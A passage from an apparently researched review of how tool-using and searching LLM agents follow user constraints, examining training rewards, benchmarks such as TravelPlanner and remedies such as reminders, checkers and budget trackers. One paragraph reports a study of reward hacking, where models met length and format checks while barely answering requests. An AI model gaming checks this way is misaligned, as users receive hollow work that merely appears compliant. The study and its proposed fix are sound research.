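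Entropy can also rise simply because the context is longer. If a search lengthens the context from 2,000 to 50,000 tokens and a head attends to them all equally, its entropy rises by ln 25, or about 3.2. That is roughly twice the difference in entropy between the easiest and hardest arithmetic problems, even though the task is no harder. Shang and colleagues say they matched the length of their problems for this reason. They also found that when the model wrote out its reasoning, entropy fell slightly (from 6.10 to 5.92 on the hardest level) even though the text got longer, so in their test entropy did reflect more than length. A search agent's context grows at every step, so its entropy would be much harder to interpret.

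Their second measure, perplexity, is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. On hard questions, perplexity fell from 120.5 to 85.4 as the instructions became more detailed, then rose to 100.7 when they became very long. This fits the idea that some guidance helps but too much is a burden. But calculating perplexity requires the correct answer, and a travel plan has many acceptable versions. Shang and colleagues present both measures as support for an analogy, not as proof of a mechanism inside the model.

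The same study tested instruction-following directly. If a single model has too little capacity, sharing the work among several copies should help. Shang and colleagues' system for doing this beat a single call to the same model by 5.3 points in mathematics and 12.2 in language tasks, but did 5.8 points worse on instruction-following. Their explanation is that following instructions imposes little load, so the effort of coordinating several copies outweighs the benefit. If they are right, models are unlikely to ignore a user's instructions because they lack capacity, at least when they don't also have to search.

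### When looking something up costs money

Two studies of shopping agents score whether the agent did what the customer asked. One of them puts an explicit price on information. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on Tool-Lab, a simulated shop built by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each detail, such as price or package weight, separately. The table shows how often they chose the product with the lowest price per unit of weight.

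| Goal | Free to inspect | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight, stated clearly | 94% | 83% |

When inspections cost money and the goal was vague, the models often didn't ask for the weight, which they needed to compare unit prices. Finding information did conflict with satisfying the customer here, but in the opposite direction from the trade-off hypothesis, because the agents did worse by searching less. Skipping an inspection may have been sensible, since few people would pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee. With a clear goal, the same charge lowered the score by 11 points instead of 60, presumably because the models knew which detail was worth paying for. The results don't show that a model reasoned worse about information it already had.

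*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests how well agents keep to a spending target when they assemble a basket of goods using coupons. Across 22 model configurations and 291 tasks, spending was within the requested range in 85 percent of responses when the customer set a maximum, 87 percent when the customer gave an explicit range and 49 percent when the customer asked to spend "around" some amount. Agents often treated "around" as an upper limit and spent too little. A shortage of reasoning after a search wouldn't obviously explain why agents failed more on one wording than on the others. Turning on a model's thinking mode also didn't always lead to more searching, and several agents used their tools in fewer rounds with it on.

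### An experiment that would test for competition

Searching and reasoning literally compete under a hard limit, but only in runs that come close to it. Outside those runs, none of these results shows that searching uses up reasoning that an agent would otherwise have applied to the user's constraints. Most of them measure correct answers, completed tasks or the amount of reasoning. The few that measure whether agents met the user's constraints either didn't vary how hard the search was or, in Tool-Lab's case, made agents search less.

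The missing experiment would make searching harder without changing the information the agent has when it plans. Testers could build two search tools for the same database of hotels and restaurants: an easy one that accepts requests such as "vegetarian restaurants under $20 near the hotel", and a hard one that searches only one street at a time and sometimes returns nothing. Every agent would keep searching until it had the same facts, and the testers would exclude any request for which an agent using either tool failed to find them all.

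If the two agents then planned from the same text, with the same number of tokens left, they would do equally well on average, since nothing else carries over from the search. This rules out the strongest form of the competition hypothesis, in which the effort of searching itself weakens the plan.

A more useful version would let each agent plan from its own record of the search. The testers would add neutral tool calls to the shorter record until both had the same length and the same number of steps, and they would put the facts in the same order and in the same positions. The records would then differ mainly in what a hard search leaves behind, such as failed queries and abandoned ideas. If the agent with the hard search met fewer of the user's constraints, the testers could change one thing at a time to find out why:

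- If allowing more tokens for the plan closed the gap, a hard limit would be the cause.
- If raising the reasoning effort for the plan closed it, the agent would have had room to reason but not the habit of doing so.
- If only removing the failed queries closed it, the agent would have had trouble using a cluttered record, which is the part of the working-memory analogy that applies to a language model.

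The testers should also count how many of the user's requirements the agent mentions in its reasoning before it writes the plan. If searching crowds out reasoning about the user's requirements, an agent that has just finished a hard search should write about as much as the other agent but mention fewer requirements. If it writes less about everything, it has developed a habit of reasoning less. If it mentions every requirement but still breaks some of them, the problem is in how it turns its reasoning into a plan.

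## Training for tool use: how it weakens or restores instruction-following

The way developers train a model to use tools can also make it worse at following instructions, even before its first search. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, keeping to a word limit or a user's preference does not raise it.

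### One training step

*Agentic-OPD* (2026) uses a typical reward for a search agent. For a question *x* with reference answer *y\**, the agent's answer *ŷ* earns

$$C(x) = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x) = y^*(x)]$$

which is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares several attempts at the same question. The advantage of attempt *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, is

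$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a user asks which of two hotels is closer to the station and wants the answer in one sentence. The table shows four attempts under two possible rewards.

| Attempt | Answer | One sentence? | Advantage if only the answer counts | Advantage if the rule counts too |
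|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Yes | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Right | No | +1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Wrong | Yes | −1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong | No | −1 | −0.58 |

When only the answer counts, attempts 1 and 2 get the same advantage, so this step teaches the model nothing about the rule. Training can teach the model to break the rule if the attempts that break it happen to be right more often. If attempt 4 had also been right, the two one-sentence attempts would have a combined advantage of −1.15 and the two longer ones +1.15. The model would then learn to write longer answers, even though nobody intended to penalise short ones.

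Many training questions contain no such rule. In those cases, any harm to instruction-following must be a side effect of training for correct answers, which changes weights that the model also uses to follow instructions.

### How much instruction-following the training costs

The largest reported effect comes from *AutoTIR* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to decide when to search, when to run code and when to do neither. Ninety percent of the reward depended on the output and ten percent on the choice of tool. The training data mixed factual questions and mathematics with ordinary instructions, for which the output reward depended on following the stated rules. The researchers then repeated the training without the instruction data.

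| Test | Full training | Without instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 43.15 | 40.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (factual questions) | 44.47 | 44.67 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 62.60 | 63.40 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.48 | 85.29 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 51.02 | 13.12 |

IFEval is a set of writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a banned word. AutoTIR's starting model scored 67.65 on it before any of this training. The instruction data therefore prevented about 70 percent of the drop in score, but the full version of AutoTIR still follows instructions less well than the starting model.

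The paper describes the IFEval score as the share of individual constraints met. But every score it reports corresponds to a whole number of IFEval's 541 prompts, so the score is probably the share of responses that meet all their constraints, and the drop in individual constraints met would be somewhat smaller. The score of 13.12 also matches that of ToRL, another model in the comparison, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

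Tools may not cause the loss in instruction-following. Search-R1, trained to search, scored 14.60 on IFEval, while SimpleRL-Zero, trained to reason about mathematics without tools, scored 7.76. Some of the models in this comparison started from a version of Qwen that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so their low scores don't necessarily mean that training weakened their instruction-following.

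*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines training for reasoning alone. Its benchmark, MathIF, attaches one to three rules to each of 420 mathematics problems, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of 23 reasoning models followed all the rules on 50.7 percent of problems. The researchers also trained four small models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

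| Training | All rules followed | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59 |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 7.86% | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for marking off its reasoning | 14.52% | 24.80 |

Imitation did more harm here than rewarding correct answers, so the reward can't be the only cause. In the other three models, reinforcement learning alone lowered the score by just 2, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, drops that could easily be due to chance.

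The length of the reasoning may matter too. Fu and colleagues gave another small model the same answer-only reward but varied the limit on how much it could write during training. The share of problems on which it followed all the rules rose from 17.1 to 19.1 percent with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, but fell to 14.3 percent with a limit of about 8,000. These differences are small, but they suggest that an answer-only reward harms instruction-following more when it also teaches the model to reason at length.

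Two studies from 2026 found little or no average loss. *CFA* (2026) reports that four text-only models trained with reinforcement learning dropped by at most 7.2 percent on any one test, and the tests included IFEval. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, rewarded two models only for correct mathematics answers, and their IFEval scores rose. Qwen3-8B-Base's single-attempt success rate increased by 6.5 points. Both models began with no training in following instructions, so they had more to gain than AutoTIR's model, which had already received such training.

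The same mathematics training did reduce the share of IFEval prompts that Qwen3-8B-Base got right at least once in 32 attempts, by 9.8 points. The model also always succeeded or always failed on more prompts than before. This matters for later training because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Developers who train for correct answers before instruction-following may therefore find some instructions harder to teach.

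### Demonstrating the rules before reinforcement learning

The AI company Poolside encountered this problem while building two coding models. Coding agents usually work under a system message that may restrict their tools or output format. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning tends to make a model forget such rules unless its training covers them explicitly. Over half of agentic tasks earned zero reward because the model broke a rule in the system message before any of its coding work was scored.

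It isn't clear which rewards this refers to. The report lists the rewards for the released models, and none of them checks whether the model followed system-message rules. An attempt earns 1 if it passes the task's tests, with small penalties for malformed tool calls, tool errors and stopping too early. The zero rewards may come from an earlier setup.

To address this, Poolside added training examples before reinforcement learning. A program generated extra requirements suited to each coding task and put them in the system message. Other models then completed the tasks while following the requirements, and the Laguna models learned to imitate them. To measure progress, a judging model split each system message into separate requirements and scored the agent's whole run against each one. Poolside checked this judge against human-labelled examples.

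Poolside reports improving both the agents' compliance and the share of coding tasks they completed in trials of different versions of this data. But the report gives no figures for either improvement, and no compliance score after the reinforcement learning that followed, the stage Poolside blames for the forgetting.

### Putting the traveller's constraints in the reward

In TravelPlanner, a correct result already includes the user's constraints, so the reward can include them too. Wu and colleagues first had small Qwen2.5 models imitate the 1,198 successful runs described earlier, then used GRPO on 1,000 artificial requests with eight attempts each. Their most detailed reward was

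$$r = s_{\text{cs}}^{\text{micro}} + s_{\text{cs}}^{\text{macro}} + s_{\text{hard}}^{\text{micro}} + s_{\text{hard}}^{\text{macro}} + s^{\text{success}}$$

Here "cs" stands for commonsense rules and "hard" for the user's constraints. As before, micro scores give partial credit and macro scores require a plan to pass every check. The last term is 1 only if both macro scores are 1. A perfect plan earns 5 points, and one that breaks only one of five user constraints earns 2.8.

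*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a similar reward with Qwen3 models and also tested GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of plans that passed each group of checks. In every case the agent had to search for the facts itself.

| Model | All commonsense rules | All user constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 71.1 | 21.2 |
| Planner-R1, 8B, detailed reward | 69.0 | 46.2 | 39.9 |
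| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| After imitation | 33.1 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| After detailed reward | 87.4 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| After success-only reward | 78.3 | 64.0 | 60.9 |

A model with 7 billion parameters thus produced almost three times as many fully correct plans as GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues' best model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 56.9 percent. But GPT-5 met all the user's constraints more often than the small models in the table, which did better on the commonsense rules that the user doesn't state. The results are good evidence that training can teach a small model to plan, but not that training made a small model better than GPT-5 at doing what the user asked.

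Part of the gain from 0.7 to 66.5 percent on user constraints comes from learning to use the tools at all. The untrained model scored 67.65 on IFEval, so it could follow simple written rules. It probably failed the user constraints because it rarely produced a usable plan.

A small agent that did all its own searching met every user constraint in two thirds of its plans. GPT-4-Turbo did so in 23.1 percent of its plans, even when testers supplied the facts. Searching therefore doesn't keep instruction-following low, at least for an agent trained on the same database with the same kinds of constraint.

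The success-only reward did almost as well as the detailed one, and the 1.9-point difference could be chance. It also scores only the outcome, but success includes meeting the user's constraints. So rewarding only correct answers seems to cause trouble mainly because "correct" leaves out those constraints, and less because intermediate steps get no credit. Partial credit matters for a model that never succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' 8B model began with no successful plans, and training on success alone failed in all five runs. Wu and colleagues' 7B model already succeeded on 19.7 percent of requests after imitation training, so some of its attempts could receive higher rewards than others.

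The training that produced these gains had mixed effects on other tasks. Training with Wu and colleagues' detailed reward lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on seven tests of factual questions from 41.9 to 36.7 percent. With a reward that used only the two macro scores and overall success, the average was 42.9 percent, and 58.9 percent of the travel plans were fully correct. Neither the factual questions nor the travel plans measure instruction-following outside travel. Zhu and colleagues did test this with Multi-IF, which gives instructions over several turns, and report that their trained models "mostly maintained or exceeded baseline performance" on it and two other outside tests.

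### Rewards for preferences

A program can check a budget, but it can't easily check whether a trip feels relaxed. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has a language model grade each response against a checklist and gives partial credit for each item. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) builds the traveller's preferences into the reward for a plan:

$$R_{\text{plan}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (R_{\text{CC}} + R_{\text{UPC}})$$

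*R*<sub>CC</sub> scores how well a plan follows commonsense rules, and *R*<sub>UPC</sub> scores how well it meets user preferences. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 0 or 1, so a plan in the wrong format gets no reward for either.

Training on instructions can also help agents follow them. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that this training raised an 8B model's score on AGENTIF, the collection of instructions from real agent applications, by 6.1 points, though the model did worse on some general tests.

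Rewarding only compliance with constraints creates the opposite problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that publicly released models trained this way met more constraints but gave worse answers. A response can pass every check on length and format while barely addressing the request. Adding a bonus for response quality raised compliance and kept quality close to or above its original level. A travel agent rewarded only for staying within budget could return an empty itinerary, so it also needs a reward for quality.

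### Telling a training effect from a runtime effect

A training effect is in the weights, so it should appear even when the model has all the facts and a short prompt. A runtime effect comes from the search, so it should shrink when testers supply the facts. Comparing a model before and after tool training won't separate the two effects well, because the earlier version may hardly be able to search. A better test would train two copies of a model to search, but reward only one for also following constraints. The scores below are invented.

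| Reward in training | Facts supplied | Agent searches | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct answers and constraints | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Leaving constraints out of the reward lowers the score by 20 points whether or not the model searches, and searching lowers it by 10 points under either kind of training. A larger drop from searching in the first row would have meant that answer-only training also made the model more vulnerable to searching.

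The search gap is the difference between the same model's scores with and without tools, so a training effect that lowers both scores equally cancels out and can't explain the gaps in TravelPlanner and TheMCPCompany. Training could contribute to these gaps only by teaching a habit that appears when the model has tools, such as reasoning less. Training is a better explanation for agents that follow instructions poorly both with and without tools.

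No published experiment fills in all four cells, but the AutoTIR comparison includes some runtime changes. A Qwen model without tool training scored 71.35 on IFEval when search results were added to its prompt, slightly above the original model's 67.65. A method that alternates between searching and reasoning, also without further training, scored only 28.84. A runtime setup can therefore severely weaken instruction-following by itself, though this method was designed for factual questions and may have used the version of Qwen without instruction training. Telling the trained AutoTIR model not to use tools lowered its score from 51.02 to 34.01. The score should have risen if tool use had been distracting the model from its instructions.

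Fu and colleagues also tested ways to intervene at runtime, without changing the models' weights. Forcing a small model to keep reasoning made it follow fewer rules. When the rules were repeated at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the share of problems on which it followed every rule rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent.

However, training may still have caused a problem that can be remedied at runtime. When Wei, Su and colleagues trained models only to follow instructions, the models got worse at mathematics. Their responses changed most in the first few tokens, as they had learned to begin with an answer instead of working step by step. Changing the opening without further training changed how often the models could find the right answer.

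## Remedies while the agent runs, and what they cost

Most people who use agents can't retrain the model, but they can repeat its instructions, split its work between several calls, delete old search results, tell it how many calls it has left, or check its plan with another program. Researchers have tested all of these, but often only by counting correct answers or completed tasks.

### Repeating the instructions

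The easiest remedy is to repeat the instructions while the agent works. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Plan to Action*, a study of 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The agent's instructions contained a plan: find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix the code and test the fix. In one of eight versions, the software repeated this plan every five steps.

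The reminders raised the share of bugs fixed with all four models, but agents followed the plan more closely only with DeepSeek-V3. If the reminders worked by bringing back a plan that agents had lost track of, compliance should have risen with more of the models. However, the compliance score measures only which kinds of step occur and the order in which they first appear. It would miss an agent that left the plan halfway through and returned to it after a reminder, which is how the researchers think the reminders help.

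How well a reminder works also depends on the quality of what it repeats. When the researchers removed a step from the plan, they found that an incomplete plan could do more harm than no plan. A list of user requirements with one missing might do similar harm.

The study doesn't report how much computation the reminders add, but it should be little. The Appleton request is about 60 tokens, so repeating it every five calls in a run of 37 calls would add about 420 tokens. Each copy goes at the end of the context, so the provider can still reuse its computation for the text before it.

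*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders of actual constraints, including what a user wants, rather than of a coding plan, which describes how to work. It used 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. An average task has about 20 hidden limits on the available tools (there is no iron, for example) and 22 hidden user preferences (such as avoiding tools that get very hot). The agent proposes a plan, learns which constraints the plan breaks and tries again. It succeeds if its plan breaks no constraints and judging models rate the plan at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.8 percent of tasks.

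To test whether forgetting caused the failures, the researchers added a list of all the constraints revealed so far to every prompt. The share of runs that ended in a plan that broke no constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 points. This is a considerable improvement, since between 9 and 32 percent of runs, depending on the model, had failed to reach such a plan without the list. But the overall success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Models do seem to neglect constraints they have already been told about, and a list helps with that, but it does little to help them find a plan that also accomplishes the task.

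In another experiment, researchers told models what was wrong with the quality of their failed plans and allowed up to six more attempts. The success rate rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that broke no constraints fell by roughly 40 points for two open models and 20 for two proprietary ones. The models fixed the fault they had just been told about but broke constraints they had previously met. A system that asks for revisions therefore has to recheck every constraint after each one.

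### Splitting the work between agents

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides travel planning between several calls to the same model. One call searches and saves the results, and another lists constraints drawn from the request, the search results and common sense. A planner then proposes an itinerary, and a checker accepts it or sends it back for revision. If the checker decides that no valid plan is possible with the facts available, another call suggests what to search for next.

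In a test with live web search, ATLAS produced fully correct plans for 84 percent of 180 requests, compared with 59 percent for a ReAct agent that searched and then planned, and 27 percent for a single agent that did everything. The testers measured these rates after two rounds of feedback telling each system which constraints its plan had broken.

| System | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
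|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |

Without feedback, ATLAS was only 5 points ahead of ReAct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its large lead with feedback shows that it made better use of corrections. A real traveller would have to notice and report every mistake to get the same benefit.

ATLAS also did better in TravelPlanner's sandbox, where it got no outside feedback. On 1,000 test requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it met all the user's constraints in 70.6 percent of plans, compared with 47.8 percent for ReAct. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were much closer, at 42.0 and 39.1 percent. On the smaller validation set, the researchers added parts of the system one at a time, using Gemini:

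| Version | All user constraints met | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Search once, then plan | 38.9% | 17.8% |
| With up to three checks | 61.7% | 31.1% |
| With up to three checks and five further searches | 76.7% | 44.4% |

Removing the constraint list from the full system lowered the share of plans that met all the user's constraints from 74.4 to 60.0 percent.

To achieve these gains, ATLAS took two to three times as long as ReAct on a typical request and wrote 9 to 14 times as many tokens. This extra computation could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Choi and colleagues also tested EvoAgent, which uses several planning agents, after a ReAct search. It wrote about as many tokens as ATLAS on a typical request but got only 12.2 percent of plans fully right. The comparison is imperfect because ATLAS wrote far more tokens on its hardest requests and could go back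 to search for missing facts.

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) splits the trip by day instead. A coordinator gives each day a city and a suggested share of the budget, and up to three agents plan different days at the same time. Each agent reads only its own search results, which keeps its context short. If an agent can't plan its day, the coordinator divides up the trip again.

On requests with five or more constraints, HiMAP-Travel got 36.8 percent of plans fully right, compared with 2.1 percent for ReAct. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting the work, because HiMAP-Travel's model had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. DeepTravel is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained it with the same model, tools and method, but it plans the days in order. Across all 1,000 test requests, HiMAP-Travel got 52.7 percent of plans fully right and DeepTravel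 44.0 percent. HiMAP-Travel met all the user's constraints in 66.1 percent of plans and DeepTravel in 60.1 percent.

Even that gap depends partly on chance in training. Over four training runs of each system, DeepTravel's results ranged from 32.5 to 50.4 percent, so its best version came close to HiMAP-Travel's average. HiMAP-Travel's results varied much less, which is itself an advantage. Extra computation during the run can't explain much of the gap. On a seven-day trip, HiMAP-Travel used about 15 percent more tokens and 11 percent more computing time, but it finished in 72 seconds instead of 190 because its agents worked in parallel. It may have learned more from each training request, since every request produced separate examples for the coordinator and for each day.

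### Deleting old search results

If clutter makes an agent worse at planning, deleting old search results might help. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested deletion in 9,400 runs by two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, on 100 tasks. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues deleted the agents' reasoning, the output of their tools or both, usually leaving a note that something had been removed. The table shows the results of deleting everything of a given kind once it was two turns old. Each cell lists Mini-SWE-agent first, and costs are relative to a run with no deletion.

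| Deleted | Tasks solved | Change in run length | Cost at a flat price per token | Cost with a discount for repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 / 74.6 | n/a | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Reasoning | 74 / 72 | +11% / −4% | 0.99 / 0.82 | 1.44 / 1.22 |
| Tool output | 69 / 70 | +19% / +73% | 0.71 / 1.01 | 1.20 / 1.67 |
| Both | 59 / 43 | +98% / reached limit | 0.98 / 1.12 | 1.97 / 3.36 |

Deleting old reasoning did little harm. Deleting old tool output caused a statistically significant drop in the number of tasks solved in only one of 14 evaluations. But 13 of the 14 scores were below the average without deletion, so it probably caused a small loss that 100 tasks were too few to confirm.

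The agents compensated by looking things up again. When the researchers deleted all old tool output, the share of file reads that repeated an earlier one rose 1.6-fold for Mini-SWE-agent and 4.6-fold for Trae agent, and the extra reads were mainly of material they had deleted. Trae agent solved 74 tasks when the researchers deleted a random quarter of the tokens in each output after two turns, but only 50 when they did so before it had read the output. It sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them.

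Deletion can also raise the user's bill. Providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it exactly matches the previous one. Deleting something near the start breaks the match, and the user pays full price for everything after the deletion. If matching text costs a tenth as much as new text, delayed deletion was no cheaper than leaving the context alone in any of the 42 evaluations that used it. Deleting in occasional large batches would break the match less often, but the study didn't test this.

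A travel agent could similarly repeat a hotel search. As with compaction, the greater danger is losing information that no search can recover, such as the user's diet. This study left the user's task intact and scored only whether the code worked, so we don't know whether deleting old results makes agents better at following instructions.

### Showing the agent its remaining budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple addition called Budget Tracker. After each tool result, it shows how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The agent also gets brief advice at the start on how to adapt to its remaining budget. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of web questions that require persistent searching.

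| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With Budget Tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as an ordinary agent with a limit of 100, for 31 percent less money. It cost more than an ordinary agent with a limit of 10, because it searched slightly more and opened almost twice as many pages. With a limit of 100, adding Budget Tracker raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points across three models and three benchmarks.

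The same researchers' larger system, BATS, also keeps an updated plan and checks each proposed answer against every clue in the question. If the check fails, BATS either continues or tries another approach, depending on how many calls remain. It also replaces the record of the attempt with a summary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6 to 24.6 percent. About half of this gain came from further attempts after it had accepted an answer. When it stopped at the first accepted answer, accuracy was 18.7 percent, and removing the check lowered that to 15.4 percent.

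Neither system was scored on following a user's preferences in these experiments. But checking an answer against several clues resembles checking a hotel against several requirements, so the same procedure might work for both.

### Checking the plan with an ordinary program

A language model that checks a plan can make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. Ordinary code is more reliable for requirements it can calculate. In HiMAP-Travel, a program tracks the money spent, the places already chosen and the means of transport. Before an agent can add an item to the plan, the program checks that the item fits the remaining budget and doesn't repeat a restaurant or attraction. Removing this program lowered the share of fully correct plans from 52.8 to 43.2 percent.

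On five-day trips, DeepTravel was within budget 98 percent of the time on the first day but only 42 percent on the fifth. HiMAP-Travel's rate fell from 99 to 91 percent. Bui and colleagues attribute DeepTravel's decline to "constraint drift", in which a growing context weakens attention to the budget. But spending adds up, so an agent that spends slightly too much every day will usually exceed the total near the end, even if its attention to the budget never changes. HiMAP-Travel's better result shows that enforcing a limit works, but not why DeepTravel overspent.

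The program doesn't check cuisines, room types, minimum stays or whether the timing makes sense. A more complete approach is to translate all the constraints into a formal problem and give it to a solver, software that searches for a combination of choices satisfying them all. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier system that combined GPT-4 with a solver and reached 93.9 percent on TravelPlanner. Its developers knew the benchmark's constraints in advance and built them in, which isn't possible for an assistant that has to work out what each new user wants. A solver also can't easily check whether a trip feels relaxed.

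### Why searching less is not a general cure

The results above mostly favor letting agents search more, rather than less, to help them follow instructions. Letting ATLAS go back for more facts raised the share of plans that met all the user's constraints by 15 percentage points, even though every version could already check and revise its plans. TravelPlanner automatically marks a plan as failing the user's constraints if details are missing or invented, so part of this gain comes from having the facts.

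ReAct agents on BrowseComp gathered too little information rather than too much. When the limit rose from 10 to 100 calls per tool, they averaged only about 14 searches, and they often stopped because they thought they had the answer or were stuck. TravelPlanner's early agents also skipped most of the flight searches they needed. Cutting the number of searches would make such agents cheaper to run, but they would have to guess more.

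More searching can still make a particular plan worse. In one example from Choi and colleagues, ATLAS planned a drive from Pittsburgh to Baltimore and back. The checker rejected the plan because the agent had looked up only the outward drive. After another search, the planner switched to flights, with the outward flight leaving at 16:51. Every detail of the new plan came from a search, but the traveller lost most of the first day in Baltimore. The original plan had included sightseeing and two meals there that day, and the new one had only dinner.

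### A safer design for the Appleton trip

These remedies could work together on the trip to Appleton, with its 1,200-dollar limit, vegetarian meals and slow pace. Before searching, the model lists these requirements, keeping the user's words beside its interpretation. A separate call then searches and returns only the relevant facts, with a source for each. The planner reads the request, the list and the facts, but not the failed searches. Finally, a program checks the prices and dates, and another call to the model checks the diet and pace.

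| Part | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written list | The diet disappears when the software summarises the conversation | The model misunderstands the diet when it writes the list |
| Separate search | Three failed distance searches clutter the planner's context | The search returns cuisines but no menus |
| Program | The trip costs too much or has no return flight | A price was wrong in the search results |
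| Model as checker | The middle day has five sights despite the request for a slow pace | The model marks a meal as vegetarian without evidence |

Suppose the planner replaces the $64 room with one that costs $150 a night. The flights cost $874, two nights cost $300 and the meals cost about $43, for a total of $1,217. The program rejects the plan because it is $17 over budget. The planner then finds a cheaper room, and the system has to check the whole plan again, because the new room might have a minimum stay of three nights.

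The diet is harder to check because, without menus, neither the program nor the model can confirm that a meal is vegetarian. The checker should be able to return "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". When it returns "unknown", the agent should try another source, such as the restaurant's website, or tell the user what it couldn't confirm. If the checker can only accept or reject, it may accept an Indian restaurant because such restaurants usually serve vegetarian food.

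The most serious error would be in the list itself. If the model writes "vegetarian options preferred" instead of "every meal must be vegetarian", the planner and checker could both follow the wrong rule and agree on a bad plan. ATLAS also lets the checker read the original request, so it could catch such an error. ATLAS still often broke two of TravelPlanner's unstated rules, which forbid repeating a restaurant and combining flights with driving. Adding those rules to its list raised the share of fully correct plans from 44.4 to 59.4 percent. For a real trip, showing the user a short list before the search begins would take a few seconds and could catch both miswritten and missing rules.
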